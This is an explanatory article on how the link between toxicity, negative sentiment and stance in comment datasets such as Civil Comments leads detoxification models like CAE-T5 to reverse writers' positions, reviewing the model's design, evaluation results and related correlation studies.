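# How the link between toxicity and negative sentiment in comment datasets distorts models that rewrite text

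## What do toxicity, sentiment and stance mean, and what is attribute transfer?

Detoxification means automatically rewriting an offensive text into a civil one that otherwise means the same. A news site might use it to offer commenters a politer wording before they post. Researchers also use the word for making chatbots less toxic, which is a different problem. Developers often train rewriting models on comments labeled only as toxic or civil. Toxic comments also tend to be negative, so a model can learn to replace criticism with praise when it should only remove the insult.

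Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, reported rewrites of this kind, which they called position reversal. They assumed, without testing this, that the cause was a correlation between toxic and negative comments in their data. Testing the assumption requires distinguishing how rude a comment is, how negative it is, and which side its writer is on, which people tend to conflate in ordinary talk.

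### Toxicity

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that works on online abuse. A toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion; the opposite is a civil comment. The definition spread with Perspective API, Jigsaw's free service for scoring comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw will shut it down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

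Under the definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make readers leave. But Jigsaw's instructions to the people who label comments require only one of these, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. A rater could therefore, in principle, label a politely worded attack on something readers hold dear as "toxic" because they expect it to drive people away. It is also doubtful that toxic comments always make readers leave. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic content from social media feeds made people spend less time on them, which suggests that some readers stay for it.

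Rudeness is no more clearly defined. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, note that raters disagree even about "I don't like you", a sentence that is plainly negative but contains no insult. Still, most definitions allow harsh criticism to be non-toxic. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) gives "severe yet rational criticism" as its example of a comment that may offend without being toxic. Detoxification depends on this distinction because a critical comment must remain critical after the toxicity is removed.

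### Sentiment and stance

Sentiment is whether a text expresses a positive, negative or neutral feeling or evaluation. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) asked annotators what kind of language the speaker was using. Positive language included support, admiration and happiness. Negative language included criticism, judgment, doubts about someone's competence, anger and sadness. Sarcasm and ridicule were a separate option, which the researchers later merged with the negative one. Language doesn't have to be rude to count as negative by this standard, so a calm, well-argued objection to a tax would qualify.

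Stance is whether the writer is for, against or neutral towards a particular target, such as a person or a policy. The same text can express different stances towards different targets. The writer of one tweet in the same collection, which begins "The pregnant are more than walking incubators", is probably for legal abortion and against the pro-life movement. The text need not mention the target. From a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate, a reader can infer that the writer opposes Donald Trump. In about 27% of the tweets that annotators judged to be against a target, the opinion was about someone or something else. Stance is somewhat harder to judge than sentiment. Even after Mohammad and colleagues set aside the tweets that divided annotators most, agreement was about 82% on stance and 86% on sentiment.

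The following invented comments, all about a plan to ban cars from a city centre, show how the three properties combine.

| Comment | Toxicity | Stance on the ban | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a moron would ban cars from the centre." | Toxic | Opposed | Negative |
| "Ban them now. The drivers whining about it are selfish pigs." | Toxic | Supportive | Negative |
| "Banning cars from the centre would be a mistake." | Civil | Opposed | Negative |
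| "Banning cars from the centre is a wonderful idea." | Civil | Supportive | Positive |
| "I am furious that a few drivers are holding up a ban we badly need." | Civil | Supportive | Negative |

The furious comment is angry from start to finish, but its writer wants the ban and is angry at the ban's opponents. Real tweets show similar mismatches between sentiment and stance. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) discusses a tweet that is negative about Mitt Romney and whose writer probably favours Barack Obama. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) includes a tweet that opposes legal abortion in positive language. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) reports that more than half of the supportive tweets in two collections were negative in sentiment.

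Detoxifying a comment can preserve, soften or reverse the writer's position. A good rewrite of the "moron" comment is "Banning cars from the centre would be a mistake", which removes the insult but keeps the opposition. "Banning cars from the centre may have some drawbacks" is softening, because the writer still opposes the ban but with much less force. "Banning cars from the centre is a wonderful idea" is a position reversal, but a check for toxicity alone would pass it because it is civil.

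### Attribute transfer

Detoxification is a kind of attribute transfer, or text style transfer, which means rewriting a text to change one property while keeping the rest of its meaning. The property might be formality, politeness or the period the text seems to come from. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, express the task as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of an output text t′ given an input text t and a desired style s.

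Laugier and colleagues set up the toxic-to-civil version with two collections of comments, one toxic and one civil, where no comment has both labels. The aim is a function f(x, a) = y, where x is the source comment, a is the desired attribute, and y is a fluent comment that has attribute a and preserves the meaning of x. If x already has the attribute, f can return x.

This formula has no separate term for stance. It covers a writer's position only as part of "the meaning of x", so protecting that position depends heavily on how well anyone can check that the rewrite keeps the meaning.

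Researchers usually judge a rewrite against three goals, each with its own automatic measure:

- **Target attribute.** The output should be civil. A trained classifier decides whether it is.
- **Fluency.** The output should read like something a person wrote. The common measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text easy to predict.
- **Content preservation.** The output should keep the original meaning. Older measures count shared words; newer ones turn both texts into lists of numbers and compare those.

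Content preservation is the hardest to measure, as Laugier and colleagues acknowledge. One of their human rewriters turned a remark about "marxist idiots" into a sentence about people who follow the doctrine of Karl Marx. The two sentences share only one word, so they scored 3.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures word overlap, while the numerical comparison gave 65.3%. Their model rewrote "dubya was a moron", a remark about George W. Bush, as "dubya was a republican", which is civil and fluent but loses the criticism.

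How a model learns the task depends on the data. Paired data, also called parallel data, match each toxic text with a civil rewrite of the same content. A developer can then treat detoxification much like translation, and the model learns from the pairs what to change and what to keep.

Such pairs are hard to collect. Laugier and colleagues asked five crowd workers to rewrite each of 500 toxic sentences. Only 427 of the 2,500 answers (17.1%) contained a new wording from a worker who thought the sentence could be rewritten. One reason is that some comments consist only of insults or threats and have no civil version. Careless work also contributed. For example, one worker rewrote an insult to a politician as "you could find out more about it".

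Unpaired data are much easier to obtain than paired data. They consist of two separate collections of text, one toxic and one civil, with no text matched to a rewrite of itself. A model trained on them has to learn what civility is from the differences between the collections, which may include subject, length, sentiment or stance as well as rudeness. Troiano and colleagues observe that such collections may share little content, which makes content preservation especially hard to learn.

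### The Civil Comments dataset

The two piles that Laugier and colleagues used came from Civil Comments, then the largest public dataset for detecting toxicity. The dataset comes from a commenting plugin of the same name for independent news sites. When the plugin closed in 2017, its owners released an archive of public comments posted from 2015 to 2017 on about 50 English-language sites around the world. Jigsaw then paid for the labels. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 1,999,514 comments.

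*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that at least three crowd workers rated each comment as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The published toxicity score is the share of raters who found the comment toxic, from 0 to 1. Developers who want a yes-or-no label commonly use a threshold of 0.5. Of the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues counted, 8% were toxic.

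The dataset also labels kinds of toxicity, such as insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity. For about 450,000 comments, raters noted which groups the text mentions, by gender, religion, race, sexual orientation or disability. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists all the fields, and none records the writer's sentiment or stance. The "likes" and "disagree" fields count readers' reactions to a comment, so they don't show what its writer thought of the policy under discussion. The "insult" score shows that raters saw an insult, but not whom it was aimed at.

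The first training example on the card is a comment that ends "Really great idea, well done!" and has a toxicity score of 0. Nothing in the record distinguishes this praise from a polite complaint with the same score.

Stance labels would also be hard to add afterwards from the text alone, because many comments are replies. A reply such as "exactly right" has a stance only in relation to the comment before it. The original raters did not see that earlier comment, although about 10,000 comments have labels from raters who did.

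### In what sense the correlation is spurious

A spurious correlation is an association in the training data that a model uses even though it is not part of the task. Borkan and colleagues explain that this happens because machine learning systems, unless constrained, often learn "the simplest associations that can predict the labels". They were concerned with identity words. In Civil Comments, 28% of comments that mention homosexual people are toxic, compared with 8% overall. An early Perspective model, trained on data with similar imbalances, gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences just because they contained the word "gay".

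A correlation in the data does not by itself show that a model relies on it. Removing the correlation and testing the model again gives stronger evidence. Niven and Kao did this in 2019 with BERT, a Google language model that had scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments. They built a version of the test without the statistical cues, and every model they tried fell to chance accuracy. *Did AI get more negative recently?* (Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues, 2022) reprints the result as an example of a critical paper.

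The link between toxicity and negativity comes from what insults mean, whereas "gay" is not an insult and is associated with toxicity because of who gets attacked online. Anyone who sincerely calls a minister a moron is saying something bad about the minister, and better sampling will not change that. The correlation is incomplete, though, because people also swear when they are delighted, and the civil critics in the table are negative without being toxic.

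Whether the correlation between toxicity and negative sentiment is spurious depends on the task. For a system that detects toxic comments, negativity is a weak but legitimate clue. A rewriting model is supposed to make a comment civil without changing its stance, so it should not treat "less negative" as part of "more civil", even if the two are associated in the language.

### The objection that sentiment is content

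Many researchers treat sentiment as a style, like formality. In *A Survey of Text Style Transfer*, Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues (2024) list it among the attributes that a system can change "without altering the rest of the text's meaning". Turning negative restaurant reviews into positive ones has long been a standard test for new methods.

Tikhonov and Yamshchikov objected in 2018 that treating sentiment as a style makes no sense. Troiano and colleagues agree, and illustrate the problem with "this restaurant has awesome pizza" and "this restaurant has awful pizza". The two sentences have the same style but make different claims about the pizza. A system that turns one into the other has therefore failed to preserve content, which makes the task contradictory. Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement in 2018, that a rewrite should keep the writer's intent, such as to make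 a criticism, even where the content shifts. Troiano and colleagues still include sentiment in their own list of styles for convenience, because so much work has gone into it.

The objection seems right, and for detoxification it makes position reversal look worse. If the evaluation in a comment is part of its content, a rewrite that turns blame into praise fails outright at preserving content, one of the three goals. But the insult in "only a moron would ban cars" is also an evaluation, so removing it removes some content, and no civil rewrite can keep all of the original's sentiment. It can still keep the sentiment's direction. One of the better outputs from Laugier and colleagues changed "just stupid" to "just wrong", which is milder but still negative.

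## What went wrong when a model learned to make news comments civil?

In April 2021, Laugier and colleagues presented a rewriting model at the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They counted only one earlier team that had tried to detoxify comments with unpaired data, though *Towards A Friendly Online Community* (Tran, Zhang and Soleymani, 2020) described another such system at about the same time. The model from the team they counted mostly replaced offensive words. Its sentences were often clumsy, but in the team's published examples they usually kept the original complaint. Laugier and colleagues' model composed new sentences, which were more fluent but sometimes took the opposite side from the original.

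### The first attempt

The earlier team, Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi (2018) at IBM Research, wrote *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* with two kinds of user in mind. Some readers might prefer a polite version of an offensive post to no post at all. If a site told writers it would block their post and offered a politer wording, some might accept it.

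The team took posts from Twitter and political discussions on Reddit and used an existing classifier to label them offensive or inoffensive. They kept only texts of 2 to 15 words. The Reddit training set had 224,319 offensive sentences and about 7.1 million inoffensive ones.

Their model was an encoder-decoder, in which one network (the encoder) turns a sentence into numbers and another (the decoder) writes a new sentence from them. Without paired examples, the team had no correct answer to compare the output with, so they trained the model with two substitutes. The first was a penalty on the decoder whenever a classifier still labelled its sentence offensive. The second was a penalty for errors in translating the inoffensive sentence back into the offensive original. This is called cycle consistency, and Laugier and colleagues later used it too.

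For consistency, the team scored the rewrites with the same classifier that had sorted the data. It classified 99.5% of the Reddit rewrites and 99.6% of the Twitter rewrites as inoffensive. Their model preserved content better than the rival system they tested, but it was less fluent. One frequent mistake was replacing almost any swear word with the same harmless word, most often "big", which produced sentences such as "you're big pathetic".

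Another output, "What a big circus this is", is odd English but still a complaint. The model changed so little text that it was unlikely to alter the opinion a comment expressed. Melnyk and colleagues acknowledged that, as a result, the method works only when the offence lies in particular words, so it can't help when someone uses ordinary words offensively.

### Building the two collections of sentences

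Laugier and colleagues wanted more fluent rewrites and turned to Civil Comments, whose toxicity labels came from people rather than a classifier. But each label applies to a whole comment, and a long comment can contain one insult among several harmless sentences. They therefore built a version of the dataset with a label for each sentence.

They first trained a classifier on the labelled comments, starting from BERT. They then split the comments into sentences and gave each a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They put sentences that scored above 0.9 in the toxic collection and those below 0.1 in the civil one, and discarded the rest to make the two collections more distinct.

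This left 90,293 toxic and 5,653,785 civil sentences for training, or about 63 civil sentences for every toxic one. To keep the civil sentences from dominating, Laugier and colleagues alternated between batches of 64 toxic sentences and batches of 64 civil ones. They set aside another 4,878 toxic sentences for testing.

About 95% of the texts the classifier flagged as toxic were toxic, but it found only 38% of the toxic texts. The researchers accepted the low detection rate because 90,000 sentences were enough to train on.

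No one labelled these sentences individually, so "toxic" here means that a classifier scored them as clearly toxic. Leaving out sentences that scored between 0.1 and 0.9 may matter even more. A sharp criticism that scored 0.3 is in neither collection, although such sentences are probably the best available examples of how to disagree without being rude. Discarding them could have made the civil collection friendlier than civil comments really are. This is an inference, because Laugier and colleagues did not report how many sentences they discarded or what those sentences were like.

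### How the model worked

The researchers named their model CAE-T5, short for "conditional auto-encoder text-to-text transfer transformer". T5 is a language model Google had already trained on a very large amount of web text. The researchers took a version with about 800 million parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and trained it further on the two collections.

To rewrite a comment, CAE-T5's encoder first compresses it into a single list of numbers, called z. In the original T5, the decoder can also access every word of the input while it writes. Laugier and colleagues removed that connection because it tied the output so closely to the input that the model hardly changed anything. CAE-T5's decoder therefore receives information about the comment only through z.

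The decoder also receives a control code, the text "civil:" or "toxic:" at the start of its output, which specifies the kind of sentence to generate. It then adds one word (or piece of a word) at a time, always selecting the most likely one.

The training had two parts. The first is a denoising loss, where a "loss" is a penalty that training tries to make as small as possible:

L_DAE = E[ −log p(x | η(x), α(x); θ) ]

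- x is a sentence from either collection, and E means the average over all such sentences.
- η(x) is a damaged copy of x. Each word has a 15% chance of damage, which usually means a blank and sometimes a random word.
- α(x) is the sentence's own label, toxic or civil.
- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- p is the probability that the model gives to the correct sentence x when it has only the damaged copy and the label.

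The minus sign and the logarithm turn a high probability into a small penalty. If the model gives a missing word a probability of 0.5, the penalty for that word is about 0.7. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6.

In slides for an October 2020 seminar, Laugier and colleagues illustrated this step with the civil sentence "this is a great article". The damaged copy has a blank in place of "is" and "the" in place of "great", and the model has to restore the original under the code "civil:". This is meant to teach the model what civil and toxic sentences look like. But every sentence keeps its own label, so this loss never requires the model to turn a toxic sentence into a civil one.

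The second part, the cycle-consistency loss, does involve a change of label:

L_CC = E[ −log p(x | f(x, ᾱ(x)), α(x); θ) ]

Here ᾱ(x) is the opposite label, and f(x, ᾱ(x)) is the model's attempt to rewrite x with that label. For a toxic sentence, the model writes a civil version and then tries to recover the toxic original from it. The penalty is large if the model assigns the original a low probability given the civil version. Each training step adjusts the parameters only through the second rewrite, back to the original. The usual method of adjusting parameters can't work through discrete word choices, so a fixed copy of the model from the previous training step produces the first rewrite.

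The total penalty is a weighted sum, L = λ_DAE L_DAE + λ_CC L_CC, and Laugier and colleagues set both weights to 1. In early trials with λ_CC at zero, the rewrites kept little of the original content. When λ_CC was twice λ_DAE, they kept too much, and more of them stayed toxic. Unlike the IBM team, the researchers used no classifier during training. They also had no term comparing the rewrite's stance with the original's, which is partly why a rewrite can reverse the stance without being penalized.

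### Good scores, modest ratings

Laugier and colleagues compared CAE-T5 with several older systems. One blanked out the words that most affected the toxicity score. Two others, cross-alignment and Style Transformer, were general attribute-transfer methods that they retrained on the new data. The combined score in the last column is the geometric mean of accuracy, similarity and the inverse of perplexity.

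| Rewrites | Civil, by the classifier | Perplexity (lower is better) | Similarity to original | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAE-T5 | 75.0% | 5.2 | 70.0% | 0.466 |
| Human rewriters | 82.0% | 9.2 | 73.8% | 0.404 |
| Blanking out words | 86.8% | 7.5 | 55.6% | 0.401 |
| Cross-alignment | 94.0% | 11.8 | 38.4% | 0.313 |
| Random civil sentences | 100% | 6.6 | 20.0% | 0.311 |
| Style Transformer (two versions) | 97.8–98.8% | 47.2–64.0 | 67.9–68.3% | 0.219–0.242 |
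| Original comment, unchanged | 0% | 6.8 | 100% | 0.005 |

CAE-T5 has the best combined score, ahead even of the human rewriters. But the humans did better on both civility and similarity, so the model's lead over them comes entirely from perplexity, which is better for predictable text. The combined score can be misleading, since random civil sentences beat both versions of Style Transformer despite having nothing to do with the comments they supposedly rewrite.

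Human ratings were much less favorable. Laugier and colleagues picked 100 toxic test comments at random and asked five crowd workers to rate each rewrite from 1 to 5, without telling them which system had written it. A rewrite counted as successful if it scored 4 or 5 on politeness, fluency and content. CAE-T5 succeeded 13% of the time, and the other systems 5% to 6%.

CAE-T5 scored highest on fluency (3.06, against 2.42 for the best rival) and on preserving the original content (2.63 against 2.20), but lowest on politeness (2.72). Nearly nine in ten of its rewrites still fell short.

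The raters were not asked about the writer's opinion. The closest question was how well the rewrite preserved "the non-toxic content" of the comment. A rater could reasonably decide that "stupid comment" has no non-toxic content for a rewrite to lose. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how often CAE-T5 changed a writer's position.

The researchers also trained the same kind of model on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, labelled "positive" or "negative", and it did well. For example, it rewrote a complaint that a place was dirty and run down, with terrible service, as praise for a clean and well-maintained place with great service. That reversal is correct on Yelp, where the task is to change the verdict. The model used the same training losses as for the news comments, and only the sentences and their labels were different. Whether the procedure learns to change a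 verdict or only its wording therefore depends heavily on how the sentences with one label differ from those with the other.

The similarity score of 70.0% is lower than the 80.2% that human rewrites scored on the same measure in the Yelp test, even though people had rewritten those reviews to say the opposite.

### Three kinds of failure

CAE-T5 failed more often on the news comments than on the reviews, and Laugier and colleagues sorted the failures into three types.

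In **supererogation**, the model adds related but unnecessary text after it should have stopped. In **hallucination**, it writes fluent text that has no basis in the comment. For example, it rewrote a comment that said, obscenely, that half of teachers don't care as "50% of teachers don't have a phd in anything". The third type is **position reversal**.

The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen rewrites by hand and found supererogation in 17% and hallucination in 34%, although the invented part was often only a few words. A rewrite could have both faults. Longer comments led to more hallucination.

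The study shows that position reversals happen but includes no figure for how often, so the rate could be one rewrite in fifty or one in five.

Several of the printed examples clearly reverse the original comment. "Stupid comment" became "interesting comment", a comment that cursed the flag became "i love the flag", and "the most idiotic post i have ever read" became "the most important thing i have read on this thread". On their conference poster, Laugier and colleagues highlighted "important" in that last rewrite as a position reversal. They marked one other reversal there, in a rewrite of "shoot me in the head if you didn't vote for trump" that began "you're right". That case is less clear because it is hard to be sure what the original writer meant.

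Other rewrites kept the criticism or lost it without turning it into praise:

| Original | Rewrite by CAE-T5 | What happened to the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| "it was irresponsible to publish this garbage" | "it was irresponsible to publish this information" | Kept, in milder words |
| "this is just so stupid" | "this is just so sad" | Still negative, but a different complaint |
| Taxpayers' money is "misspent by idiots" | It is "stolen by uncaring bureaucrats" | Kept, with a more serious accusation |
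| "bill o'reilly is a narcissistic sociopath" | "bill o'reilly is a neo-liberal" | Replaced by a political label |
| "dumb people vote for trump" | "most people vote for trump" | Gone, and the new claim could please his supporters |

In these rewrites, the model often found a civil way to stay critical, which suggests it wasn't simply turning everything negative into something positive. The clearest reversals tend to occur in short comments whose whole message is the insult. If "stupid" is a comment's only description of its target, the model must replace it with another description, and the civil collection presumably contains many friendly ones. But the researchers chose which examples to print, so the pattern may not hold for the rest of the test set.

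CAE-T5 can also make civil comments toxic, which Laugier and colleagues mentioned as a possible misuse. The opinion sometimes flipped in this direction too. "Great effort and great season" became "stupid and horrible move by this team". A comment praising Canadian teachers as the foundation of a great country became a claim that Canadians are the dumbest people in the country. When the original was already critical, the model could simply add an insult, changing "that decision" to "that stupid decision".

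These flips are weaker evidence than they seem that the model had confused toxicity with negativity. Almost any insult added to a compliment makes it negative, so even a perfect system would struggle to write a toxic version of "great season" that was still praise. This explanation doesn't apply when the model rewrites toxic comments as civil ones, since "not a good comment" is both civil and negative.

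### "We assume"

Laugier and colleagues attributed supererogation and hallucination to "the probabilistic nature of generation". That isn't very convincing, because CAE-T5 always picked the most probable next word instead of sampling at random. A more likely cause is z, the single list of numbers that has to represent the whole comment. The researchers reached a similar conclusion about their Yelp results, writing that z "does not fully capture the semantics".

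They explained position reversal differently: "we assume that position reversal is due to bias in the dataset". By bias they meant the link between toxic and negative comments. They added that the model therefore tends to turn offensive comments into supportive ones, whereas a person would turn an attack into polite disagreement.

The explanation is plausible, and the paper rightly presents it as an assumption ("we assume"). The paper doesn't measure sentiment in either collection or report an experiment on data in which toxic and civil sentences were equally negative. The phrase "tends to" overstates the evidence, because nobody counted the reversals. Some reversals may also be hallucinations that happen to be friendly, which the paper doesn't rule out. If z has lost the writer's opinion, the decoder has to generate one without it.

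In the seminar slides, Laugier and colleagues used an example to explain how the trained model makes a comment civil. The input was "you write stupid comments" and the output was "your comments are great". They presented this as an ordinary case of transfer, although the output reverses the meaning of the input. The example may have been invented to explain the procedure, but a few months later their paper listed this kind of rewrite as a failure.

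### What happened when people tried

The claim that a person would rewrite an attack as polite disagreement is easier to check, because the researchers had asked people to do the task. Only 427 of the 2,500 answers in that trial were usable.

The instructions told workers to make each sentence less rude and keep its basic meaning. Workers could also tick a box to say that they saw no way to rewrite the comment, or that it was fine as it stood. The sample answers mostly kept the writer's side of the argument. Two of them were softer than the originals but still critical. A question about how much of a "lying hypocrite" Donald Trump is became "I don't trust Trump", and an attack on the Confederate flag as the flag of "traitors, losers and racists" became a statement that it represents values the writer doesn't share, such as disloyalty and racism.

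One less faithful sample answer turned "you are ignorant and a race baiting bigot" into advice to read more about the topic and a remark about becoming more tolerant, which only hints at the accusation of bigotry. Even the people who designed the task sometimes had to drop part of the message to make it polite.

The workers' rewrites were decent, but the classifier still scored 18% of the 427 as toxic. They were also less predictable than ordinary civil comments, with a perplexity of 9.2 against 6.6. The higher perplexity made Laugier and colleagues doubt the quality of paired data from crowd workers. They didn't report how many of the 427 kept the writer's position, so the contrast between human and machine rewrites rests on the instructions and a few examples.

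Other researchers soon collected more pairs. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, trained the same version of T5 on 2,222 of these pairs and tested it on the news comments. Its rewrites were much closer to the originals than CAE-T5's, with a similarity of 87.9%, but only 52.2% were civil.

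## How closely are toxicity, negativity and opposition linked in labelled comments?

Laugier and colleagues blamed position reversal on a link between toxic and negative comments, but did not measure that link. Other researchers have measured similar links, mostly in tweets and in discussions between Wikipedia editors. Toxic comments tend to be more negative, but the correlation is moderate at best. The link between offensive language and opposition looks even weaker. The figures below are only a rough guide to Civil Comments, the dataset that Laugier and colleagues used, because they all come from other datasets. Civil Comments has no sentiment or stance labels.

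### Toxicity and negative sentiment

The most direct figures come from Brassard-Gourdeau (2019), in *Toxicité et Sentiment*, a master's thesis whose chapters he wrote with his supervisor, Richard Khoury. They wanted to catch users who evade keyword filters with misspellings such as "kl urself", and reasoned that a hostile tone is harder to disguise than a word. To check whether tone was a useful signal, they scored the sentiment of every comment in three collections and correlated it with toxicity. A correlation of 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 would mean that toxicity always rises in step as sentiment falls.

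| Comments | Number | Measure of toxicity | Correlation with sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Over 880,000 | Risk level from a commercial moderation tool | −0.24 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | Over 100,000 | Share of about ten crowd workers who called the comment toxic | −0.38 |
| Wikipedia talk pages, from a Kaggle machine-learning contest | About 160,000 | How many of six labels, such as "insult" and "threat", human raters applied | −0.32 |

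If these are ordinary (Pearson) correlations, differences in sentiment account for only about 6% to 15% of the variation in toxicity.

The true link may be stronger, because the measure of sentiment was crude. Brassard-Gourdeau combined three published lists of positive and negative words and counted only the three strongest words of each kind in a comment. The lists lacked insults such as "nut job", and "gay" counted as positive even when the writer meant it as an insult. He tested the method on 2,465 news comments, leaving out sarcastic comments and those where annotators disagreed about the sentiment. Even on these easy cases, the scores of positive and negative comments overlapped by about 63%, where 100% would mean the method couldn't tell them apart.

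Another flaw could make the link look stronger than it is, because the same words can affect both measures. A word list counts "idiot" as negative whatever the sentence means, and the word probably also makes raters call the comment toxic. Consistent with this, when Brassard-Gourdeau reversed the scores of words that followed a negation such as "not", the sentiment scores became slightly more accurate, but the correlation on the first Wikipedia collection weakened from −0.38 to −0.35. This is limited evidence, though, because his method identified exactly which words a negation affected in only 9% of test sentences.

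It is also unclear what such scores measure. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) points out that popular sentiment tools mix emotion with opinion. One of these tools, SentiWordNet, is among the three lists Brassard-Gourdeau used. His correlations can't show whether toxic comments are angrier than civil ones or more critical. The difference matters for detoxification because a rewrite can drop the anger but should keep the criticism.

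Kang and Hovy (2021), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, studied offensiveness alongside 14 other properties of text, including sentiment, politeness and humour. They trained one model to recognise all 15, ran it on a million tweets and correlated its predictions. Positive tweets tended to be inoffensive, and angry ones offensive. Two annotators rated how plausible the pairings were, and gave the one between positive sentiment and inoffensiveness 4.7 out of 5, but this rating doesn't show how strong the link is.

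The larger problem is that a model supplied all the labels. If it tends to label negative tweets as offensive, the two labels will be correlated even if the properties themselves are not. Kang and Hovy also had people label 500 texts for all 15 properties. On these, the model's F1 score for offensiveness was only 45.9 out of 100, against 93.4 on test data from the same collection as its training data. (F1 falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.) The human labels showed similar tendencies, but 500 texts were too few for statistical significance. The annotators also agreed much less about offensiveness than about sentiment, with scores of 0.41 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

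### Offensive language and opposition

Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, labelled 3,000 tweets from around the 2020 US presidential election for stance towards Donald Trump, stance towards Joe Biden, and whether they contained hateful or offensive language.

| Stance of the tweet | Offensive tweets, by stance on Trump | Offensive tweets, by stance on Biden |
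|---|---|---|
| Against | 156 of 842 (18.5%) | 108 of 404 (26.7%) |
| In favour | 101 of 780 (12.9%) | 141 of 1,236 (11.4%) |
| Mixed | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 6 of 47 (12.8%) |
| Neutral | 18 of 341 (5.3%) | 10 of 326 (3.1%) |
| Candidate not mentioned | 76 of 1,017 (7.5%) | 87 of 987 (8.8%) |

Tweets opposing each candidate were offensive more often than tweets supporting him, but about 81% of those against Trump and 73% of those against Biden contained no offensive language. Among tweets that took a side, the counts give a correlation between opposition and offensiveness of about 0.08 for Trump and 0.18 for Biden.

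Supporters were also two to four times as likely to be offensive as people who mentioned a candidate neutrally, so offensive language is linked to supporting a candidate as well as opposing one. This makes sense because people who support one candidate often insult the other. The offensiveness label doesn't record whom a tweet insults, so a tweet that praises Trump and abuses Biden counts as offensive and pro-Trump.

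A rewriting model that learns from a toxic collection and a civil one depends on the reverse comparison, which is how stance differs between the two collections. Among tweets that took a side on Trump, 61% of the offensive ones were against him, compared with 50% of the inoffensive ones. For Biden, the figures were 43% and 21%. Support was more common in the civil tweets for both men, as Laugier and colleagues' explanation requires. But the gap is small for Trump, and even among the offensive tweets, more supported Biden than opposed him.

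The gap for Biden is probably too large. Grimminger and Klinger collected tweets with search terms that included "Sleepy Joe", "Slow Joe", "Phony Kamala" and "Monster Kamala", but no insulting nickname for Trump or his running mate, Mike Pence. They also told annotators to treat name-calling as offensive. The search therefore added tweets that were likely to be both against Biden and labelled offensive. Grimminger and Klinger acknowledge this bias. They also advise caution because Twitter did not fully explain how it selected the tweets it supplied.

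### Negative sentiment and opposition

The third link, between negative language and opposition, varies widely by topic. Mohammad and colleagues tested how well sentiment alone could predict stance in 1,249 tweets. They converted human sentiment labels into stances using one rule per topic, counting positive tweets as supportive and negative ones as opposed, or the reverse, whichever scored better. An automatic sentiment classifier could hardly beat that score, because it would misjudge the sentiment of some tweets and wouldn't know in advance which rule to use.

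Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for supportive and opposed tweets, out of 100. For comparison, the middle column shows the score from always guessing the most common stance.

| Topic | Most common stance | Stance from sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 42.1 | 65.8 |
| Hillary Clinton | 36.8 | 62.2 |
| Feminist movement | 39.1 | 61.7 |
| Legalization of abortion | 40.3 | 41.3 |
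| Climate change is a real concern | 42.1 | 34.3 |

Sentiment helped predict stance on Clinton, but it barely helped on abortion and was worse than guessing on climate change. People who worry about the climate have plenty of reasons to sound negative. Most tweets about atheism used positive language and most opposed atheism, so positive language probably went with opposition on that topic, presumably because believers were praising their faith.

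Knowing what an opinion is about also helps. When Mohammad and colleagues added human labels for whether a tweet's opinion concerned the topic itself or something else, the score for Clinton rose from 62.2 to 72.5, while the score for abortion barely changed. Negativity may therefore be a better sign of opposition when the target is a person than when it is a policy, though one politician is limited evidence.

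*Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* adds a collection that is closer to a comment section, with 6,324 replies about antisemitism, gender, immigration and LGBTQ issues. Annotators could see the tweet each reply answered. Of the replies about LGBTQ issues, 30% were negative but only 7% were opposed. Across this collection and the one from Mohammad and colleagues, fewer than a third of tweets were both negative and opposed, and fewer than a tenth were both positive and supportive, so most tweets had neither combination.

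### Where the links come from

Some of the link between toxicity and negativity comes from what insults mean, and the rest depends on how people built the dataset. In *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets*, Schoch, Du and Ji (2021) make this distinction for text style transfer in general, separating the properties of a style itself from those that come from the source of the texts and the way people labelled them. They studied six collections of paired sentences, none of them about toxicity, and concluded that researchers need to consider both kinds of property together.

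Controversial topics attract negative language from both sides. About 60% of the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected were negative, although only about half were against the target. Toxic and civil comments under a news story will differ less in sentiment if the civil commenters are also mostly complaining, and more if many of them are offering thanks or congratulations. News sites carry both kinds of civil comment, so the overall link in Civil Comments could be stronger or weaker than in political tweets.

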